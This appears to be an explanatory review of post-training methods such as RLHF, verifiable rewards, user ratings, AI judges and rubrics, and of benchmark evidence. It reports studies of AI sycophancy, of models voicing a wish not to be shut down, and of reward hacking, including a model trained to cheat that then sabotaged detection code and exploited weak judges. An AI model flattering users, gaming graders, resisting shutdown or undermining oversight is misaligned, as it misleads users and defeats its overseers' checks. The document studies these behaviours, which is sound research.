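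*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the cause as an open question and lists the limit on updates, memorised tests and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. According to Mao and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the limit on updates and favours the strength of the starting model, arguing that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two versions of OLMo on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version still gained more on average, so the quality of the answers can't be the only factor.

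### Traits that nobody labelled

Labels can also change behaviour that they don't cover. More than 96% of the data for InstructGPT was in English, but the model learned to follow instructions in other languages and to answer questions about code, though it sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. OpenAI gave examples of this generalisation but did not measure it systematically. The result is still encouraging for developers who can't find labellers in every language.

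Unwanted traits can spread in the same way. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) examines sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. A simulated user described himself, including his political views, then asked a question on which people with different views disagree. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer.

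The base models had this sycophancy before RLHF. RLHF didn't remove it, and the reward models gave sycophantic answers higher scores, so further training would tend to preserve it. Other traits grew with RLHF, as models with more of it expressed stronger views on gun rights and immigration and more often said they didn't want to be shut down. The labellers had chosen helpful and harmless answers, and presumably nobody had set out to reward these opinions.

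Faulty graders can also lead a model to misbehave outside the tasks they grade. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks whose graders it could fool. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by cooperating with fictional criminals. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training with RLHF made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

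Anthropic mostly prevented the model from misbehaving elsewhere simply by saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though the model still cheated. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how it interprets the rewarded behaviour. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the methods of cheating, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does. This risk gives builders of training tasks another reason to close loopholes, though they already find it hard to close them all.

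### Losses of calibration and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions and found an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after post-training. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the cause of the wider gap is not specific to it.

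Text prediction penalises a model for stating the wrong probabilities, while reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the best answer every time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A model that chooses between them in those proportions will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), but one that always gives the first answer will be right 60% of the time. Training on rewards therefore pushes the model towards certainty, even when its original probabilities were accurate.

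The same pressure reduces the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, and 10% of attempts succeed by the first and 1% by the second. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57% by the first method and 8% by the second. The first method gets most of the reinforcement and becomes more common, and the second may disappear. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers from the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 after reinforcement learning.

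*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The base models' advantage matters most when a developer can make many attempts and check them all.

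Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost always solve both problems at least once, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that making the trained models' outputs more random recovered only part of what the models had lost. But higher accuracy may not require a large loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model with 4% of its tokens replaced was nearly as accurate on one attempt as the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The method requires running both models for every token, so it is more a diagnostic tool than a practical one.

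### Problems that the base model cannot solve

Yue and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning methods then in use added no new reasoning abilities. Given enough attempts, the base models could solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

With enough attempts, a model might guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

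The overall count can hide new abilities, though. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell. This weakens Yue and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't prove that the new solutions were beyond the base model, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

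Training for longer and on more varied tasks may expand the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in an experiment called ProRL. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that this range kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. Wu and colleagues also found that training Qwen with correct rewards took it past their estimate of its ceiling on arithmetic it couldn't have memorised.

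Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so even the base model has some chance of producing any solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving simple skills can create complex abilities that the base model effectively lacked. For example, if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on simpler problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the whole solution about 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but a user would reasonably say that the trained model had gained an ability.

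Artificial tasks let researchers control which combinations of skills a model is trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and find solutions with new structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models learned separate mathematical skills well but nearly always failed when a problem required two of them together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

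A few examples of combining skills may be enough to close this gap. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. They improved substantially if their earlier demonstrations had included two-part problems, but otherwise didn't improve, although they could do each part separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) added two-part problems to the reinforcement learning itself, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. *Select and Improve* acknowledges, however, that its results conflict with a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

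Theoretical work is also inconclusive. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired behaviour well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes the middle position that training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. All these comparisons use open models, most far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they may understate what longer training of a larger model can add.

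Developers can expect a few labels to improve a model a lot when the base model sometimes succeeds at the task. When it never succeeds, an answer key alone gives training no correct answers to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the developer then has to supply some other structure first, such as a sequence of easier problems. Yue and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems it could solve. The strongest model has no stronger model to imitate, so its first examples have to come from people or from easier problems it can already solve. Researchers don't yet agree on how far training on easier problems can extend a model's abilities.

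## Released systems: progress by domain and the effect of user ratings

Most of those experiments used small open models, while companies train much larger ones on many kinds of task at once. Wei's verifier's law implies that AI learns fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. If that is right, the released models should have improved most in mathematics and code, and least in work that people have to judge.

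### Mathematics, code and office work

Progress in mathematics fits the prediction. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 35.4% for GPT‑5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for Astra, released in September. QbitAI reports 97.6% for Astra, or 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected set. Some of the rise since April may come from the corrections, because the earlier version seems to have marked some right answers as wrong.

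Code has improved quickly too, though public tests may exaggerate by how much. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks through the command line, and software tests the result. On version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, about two months older, scored 40%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Mercor made an extended, held-out version of the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the public tasks but 47.5% on Mercor's, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored about 39 points lower on Mercor's version. Either the models had learned from the public tasks or Mercor's are harder. Mercor sells training tasks, so it benefits if public scores look inflated.

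OpenAI's GDPval test measures progress on office work, which has no answer key. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks that took an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

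| When | FrontierMath Tier 4 (answer key) | GDPval (wins or ties against a professional) |
|---|---|---|
| Model from May 2024 | – | 13.7% (GPT-4o) |
| July–October 2025 | about 5% | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| April 2026 | 35.4% (GPT-5.5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | – |

Models have clearly improved at work that people judge. But the two columns can't show which domain is easier to train, because they measure different things. A model that scores 50% on GDPval does about as well as a professional, while one that scores 50% on Tier 4 solves half of a set of problems that would each take a specialist hours or longer.

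Scores on GDPval may also have risen quickly because much of the work is easier to check than it looks. Experts most often rejected the work of Claude, Gemini and Grok because it didn't follow the instructions, and GPT-5's because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. A program or a model can detect black squares in a legal document without being able to judge whether the advice is sound.

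Good layout may also have made the work look better than it was. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied only 14% of comparisons when the task called for plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) infers that design swayed the graders, as style swayed the crowd workers in earlier experiments. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so Claude may have been worse at those jobs. Clients also have good reason to prefer a well-designed presentation.

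Even experts who spent more than an hour on each comparison agreed with one another only 71% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often, though GDPval's graders could also declare a tie, which makes agreement harder. The comparisons were expensive as well:

7 models × 220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 13,860 comparisons

The expert gradings would cost about $1.5 million if each took an hour and was paid at Mercor's average expert rate of $111 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost as a limitation and offer an automatic grader that agrees with the experts 66% of the time.

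### Longer and messier work

GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and require no conversation with a client. Models do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what matters, as in AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in mid-2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources, which hurried judges would probably miss too.

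Some of these low scores are due to the scoring rule. Missing one of a task's many criteria fails the whole task, just as one wrong step invalidates a proof. Surge AI, which sells human labels, applies a similar standard in GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on documents such as loan agreements and hospital discharge summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on GDP.pdf, compared with 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. When Artificial Analysis ran GDP.pdf itself, Sol scored 27% and Astra 31%. Its *GDP.pdf Benchmark* now lists Gemini 4 Neon first with 33.4%. Scores on GDP.pdf have risen much more slowly than scores on Tier 4 did over a similar period.

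In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a benchmark that covers 11 fields and gives a model up to eight hours per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Developers pay experts for judgement in both fields, but the low scores are limited evidence that reliance on human feedback restricts which capabilities can be trained. GDPx also includes software engineering and chip design, and a best overall score of 12% means that models failed most of the long tasks in fields with good automatic tests too. Safety filters lowered some scores, and the 14 start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers.

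An upgrade can make a model better at one kind of work and worse at another. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, but about 45 points lower on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which uses chess-style ratings. With that gap, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. These two results would fit a model trained mainly on work that software can check, but two others don't. Astra fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, a coding test, and rose by about 90 rating points on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns on each GDPval task, while Sol took 45, so Astra's lower rating there may reflect less effort rather than less ability.

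### Two research papers

AI research includes both tasks with a fixed measure of success and tasks without one, which allows a comparison within one field. In several experiments, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have beaten human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents could also handle a question with no such measure.

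An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model was trained on. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's paper.

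They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance had expected technical errors the agents couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked research judgement. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

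Both kinds of task are AI research, so the amount of online writing about the subject can't easily explain why agents succeed at one and fail at the other. That favours the explanation based on checking. But the open-ended questions also took longer and left more decisions to the agent, and a program could have detected some of the failures instantly. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both agents left more than half their model budget unspent after Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. Developers may therefore not have trained these models much on projects of this kind, whatever the cost of grading them.

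AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors found. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and the agents added caveats in response instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might be good enough to train on. Two bad papers can't establish that, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right both times.

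The human verdicts also have weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but the sample is still two questions. Ordinary peer review would have been blind but much less reliable. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

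### Text, money and the choice of tests

Models may be good at mathematics and code because the internet contains a lot of both and often shows how the work is done. A textbook solution shows how to get from the problem to the answer, and a public code repository often records a bug, its repair and the test that the repair passed. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because there is also a lot of fiction and legal writing online. But the notes in which a lawyer decides which argument to drop are usually confidential. Base models may therefore start with more of the useful knowledge in some fields than in others, before any grader is involved.

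Differences in spending are another possible cause. Mercor's map shows that public tests cover computing and mathematics much better than healthcare, and private spending may be just as uneven. The effect of spending is hard to separate from the effect of checking, because the same spending could have different motives. If developers spend more on code because its graders are cheap and reusable, then spending is how easy checking leads to progress. If they do so because programmers are good customers, or because they want AI to help with their own work, spending is a rival explanation.

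The choice of tests can also create an apparent pattern. An answer key lets anyone rerun a test on each new model, so mathematics produces long series of scores. Kirgis and colleagues had the resources to study only two papers. In creative writing, it can be hard even to say what counts as an error. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect. Human checkers confirmed that this had spoiled 92% of a sample of answers to technical questions, but only 59% of a sample of creative writing. Where tests are this hard to build, there may be no record of how much models have improved.

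GDPval scores could have risen because OpenAI bought more expert judgement, because it wrote better rubrics, or because skills learned in mathematics and code carried over to office work. These explanations would have very different implications for how much human judgement limits training, but the scores alone can't distinguish them. Outsiders could separate them better if developers published what they train on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full description of the rewards behind ChatGPT, which concern whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. But OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each reward or the number of labels behind it.

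### Persuasion

Persuasion looks like a counterexample to verifier's law, since there is no answer key for changing someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table gives the average shift compared with a non-political chat.

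| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, points | AI's extra shift, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, the people being persuaded could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

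Persuasion can be measured without an answer key or an expert to judge the arguments, because people report their own opinions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which would cost £2.80 at the £12 an hour that the researchers paid ordinary persuaders. One GDPval comparison costs about $111, calculated the same way. Christiano contrasts winning Bob's vote, which is measurable, with helping him decide. Persuasion is the first kind of aim, so expert-level AI persuasion fits the law quite well.

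However, ease of measurement may not explain why the models were persuasive. The researchers prompted companies' general-purpose models to rely on information, and there is no public evidence that the companies had rewarded persuasion directly. The models' main advantage was volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Training on text prediction alone could give a model broad knowledge and fluent writing, which are much of what it needs to persuade.

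A persuader can make many claims without all of them being accurate. Earlier research found that supplying information was the best strategy for AI persuaders, and that conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners also couldn't tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If a developer trained a model on changes in listeners' opinions, that feedback would do little to discourage false claims.

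The quick measurement also overstates the lasting effect. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who wanted to reward durable persuasion would have to wait months for each score.

### Thumbs, votes and accepted code

Users of AI products give developers more judgements than any team of contractors could, and for free. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

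OpenAI attributes the flattery only partly to the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' preference for agreeable answers probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

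A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when ratings count for one third. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because in this example the ratings already measure accurately what users like.

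OpenAI missed the model's sycophancy partly because its checks relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good, as one would expect from a model trained on users' approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and has since said that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

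Public rankings based on users' votes have a similar weakness. On Arena, formerly LMArena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked second for agents, but OpenAI ranked only tenth for text, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several models from one rival can fill the places above OpenAI. Still, people voting on a chat answer reward whatever they notice in a short time, and the experiments on fluent text suggest that this includes length and confidence.

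Developers can also improve their position on a ranking by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If a company enters ten equally good versions, and each version's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the published rating will be about 15 points too high on average. That corresponds to winning only 52% of comparisons instead of 50%, but it can be enough to overtake a close rival. If the versions differ in style, the company will also tend to release the one whose style attracts votes.

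Coding tools can learn from what users do instead of what they say. An editor that suggests the next few lines of code can record whether the programmer accepts them. This judgement comes within seconds from someone who knows the program, but usually before anyone has run the code. A tool can also inflate its acceptance rate by making only easy suggestions. If it makes 40 and has 36 accepted, its rate is 90%, but it does less for its user than a tool that makes 100 suggestions and has 60 accepted. The developer therefore has to decide how to weigh useful suggestions against interruptions, and can't work that out from acceptance data alone.

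### What users' comments add

Users sometimes explain what is wrong with an answer, which is more informative than a thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected such comments from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers with and without the comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

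They then selected the cases in which only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer in 34% of the cases from the larger model and 54% of those from the smaller one. In the rest, it either chose the answer that still had the problem or the result was a tie. Revisions made without a comment contained more stylistic changes, and the AI judge seems to have preferred them for that reason.

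The results from real conversations are uncertain because an AI judge also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). On the answers with planted errors, where the error was known, kappa was 0.81 and the pattern was similar but weaker. Comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%, and the judge picked the corrected answer 55% of the time. Telling the model only that something was wrong raised its success rate to 90%.

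Comments also need sorting before a developer can train on them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a preference, and a model trained on that comment might start giving everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used software that classified about 48% of the critical comments as ones that would apply to anyone asking the same question. They gave comments to models that were revising answers, but didn't train models on them. The experiment therefore shows that comments contain useful information, but not how much a model would learn from training on them.

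The AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was worse at recognising corrections it couldn't have made by itself. When it judged pairs of answers from the smaller model, it picked the corrected one 88% of the time if it could have fixed the error without help, but 72% of the time if it had needed the user's comment. A developer who uses an AI judge to decide which comments are worth learning from is therefore more likely to discard the ones containing information the model lacks.

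## Trials of substitutes for human judges

### AI judges and written principles

Developers have used language models in place of human judges since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, describe the method as generating training data from a list of principles that people have written. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers serve as demonstrations. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices train a reward model, as people's choices do in RLHF. People still have to write the principles and check whether the finished model behaves as they intended.

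An AI judge's verdict costs little, from about 1/80 of a cent for grading one rubric criterion in *Autorubric* to 40 cents for grading a whole proof.

AI judges agree with experts more closely in some subjects than in others. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges scored a model's work on three scales, and five experts scored 135 of the same examples. Agreement (kappa) between the judges and the experts' combined verdict was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts on every scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations with experts' scores from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases, and correlations ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for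 consistency with the verdict.

Some comparisons make the AI judge look better than it is. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 experts rate a model's answers to business problems. The average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.158, and the AI judge's scores correlated much more strongly with the experts' average. But an average is easier to match than one person's opinion. If the experts were all equally reliable, each one's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so averaging alone would more than double the correlation.

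### Errors that AI judges share

Averaging removes independent mistakes, so a developer might hope to correct a cheap judge by adding more cheap judges. How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth 4.6 and no number would be worth five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

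Better models don't seem to solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate commercial models, including models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but the experiment couldn't separate them.

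In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from riddles of many cultures, AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of around 0.8). But they rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. Training on such verdicts would discourage good answers that nobody had anticipated. The AI judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so a second AI judge would often have confirmed a wrong rejection.

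When the AI judges did disagree, people tended to disagree too. This suggests that a developer could let cheap judges settle the clear cases and pay experts for the doubtful ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, propose a method of this kind:

1. Choose one of several cheap checkers, favouring those that have done well for their price.
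2. Combine its score with the share of the model's other attempts that reached the same answer.
3. Accept the answer above one threshold, reject it below another, and pay for a reliable check in between.
4. Occasionally pay for a reliable check on a confident verdict as well, and use all the results to adjust the thresholds.

In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, where known answers stood in for the costly check, the method was more accurate and cheaper than any single checker. Without the last step, the random checks, a checker's confident errors would go undetected. But random checks mostly measure how common these errors are and remove few of them. If 4% of 10,000 confident verdicts are wrong and an expert reviews 200 of them, the expert will find about eight errors and leave roughly 390 in the training data.

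### Training on rubrics

A rubric lists what an AI judge should look for in the answer to a particular question, which a general principle can't do. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics as the reward in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. For each prompt, a language model turned a reference answer into an average of 7.5 weighted criteria. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

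One prompt concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is harmful. The table shows how two invented answers score on a slightly simplified version of the rubric. The long answer shows the calculation and recommends all 780 units. The short one recommends about 150 and explains why, but doesn't show any calculation.

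| Criterion | Points | Long answer, strict judge | Long answer, lenient judge | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then reduces the dose | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
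| Calls the acidity severe and advises caution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 8 (35%) | 13 (57%) | 10 (43%) |

The lenient judge gives full points to an answer that meets half of a two-part criterion, which is enough to rank the dangerous answer above the safe one.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark rather than adding up points. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment they also trained on some of these conversations, which let them compare the physicians' rubrics with AI-written ones.

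| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model derived from good answers, so experts may not need to write the criteria if they supply the answers. The scores need more caution, because in the main tests on HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models. Any habit it wrongly rewarded in training would also have raised the test score. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, training with rubrics beat training with marks out of ten by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31%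 on HealthBench.

### How models exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rewards from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their judgements did not affect the reward.

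Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy according to its training judge, and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in medicine about as much as the small model did.

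The same difference appeared on HealthBench. The model trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other model kept improving. The weak judge's reward rose throughout, so the developer could not have detected the decline from it.

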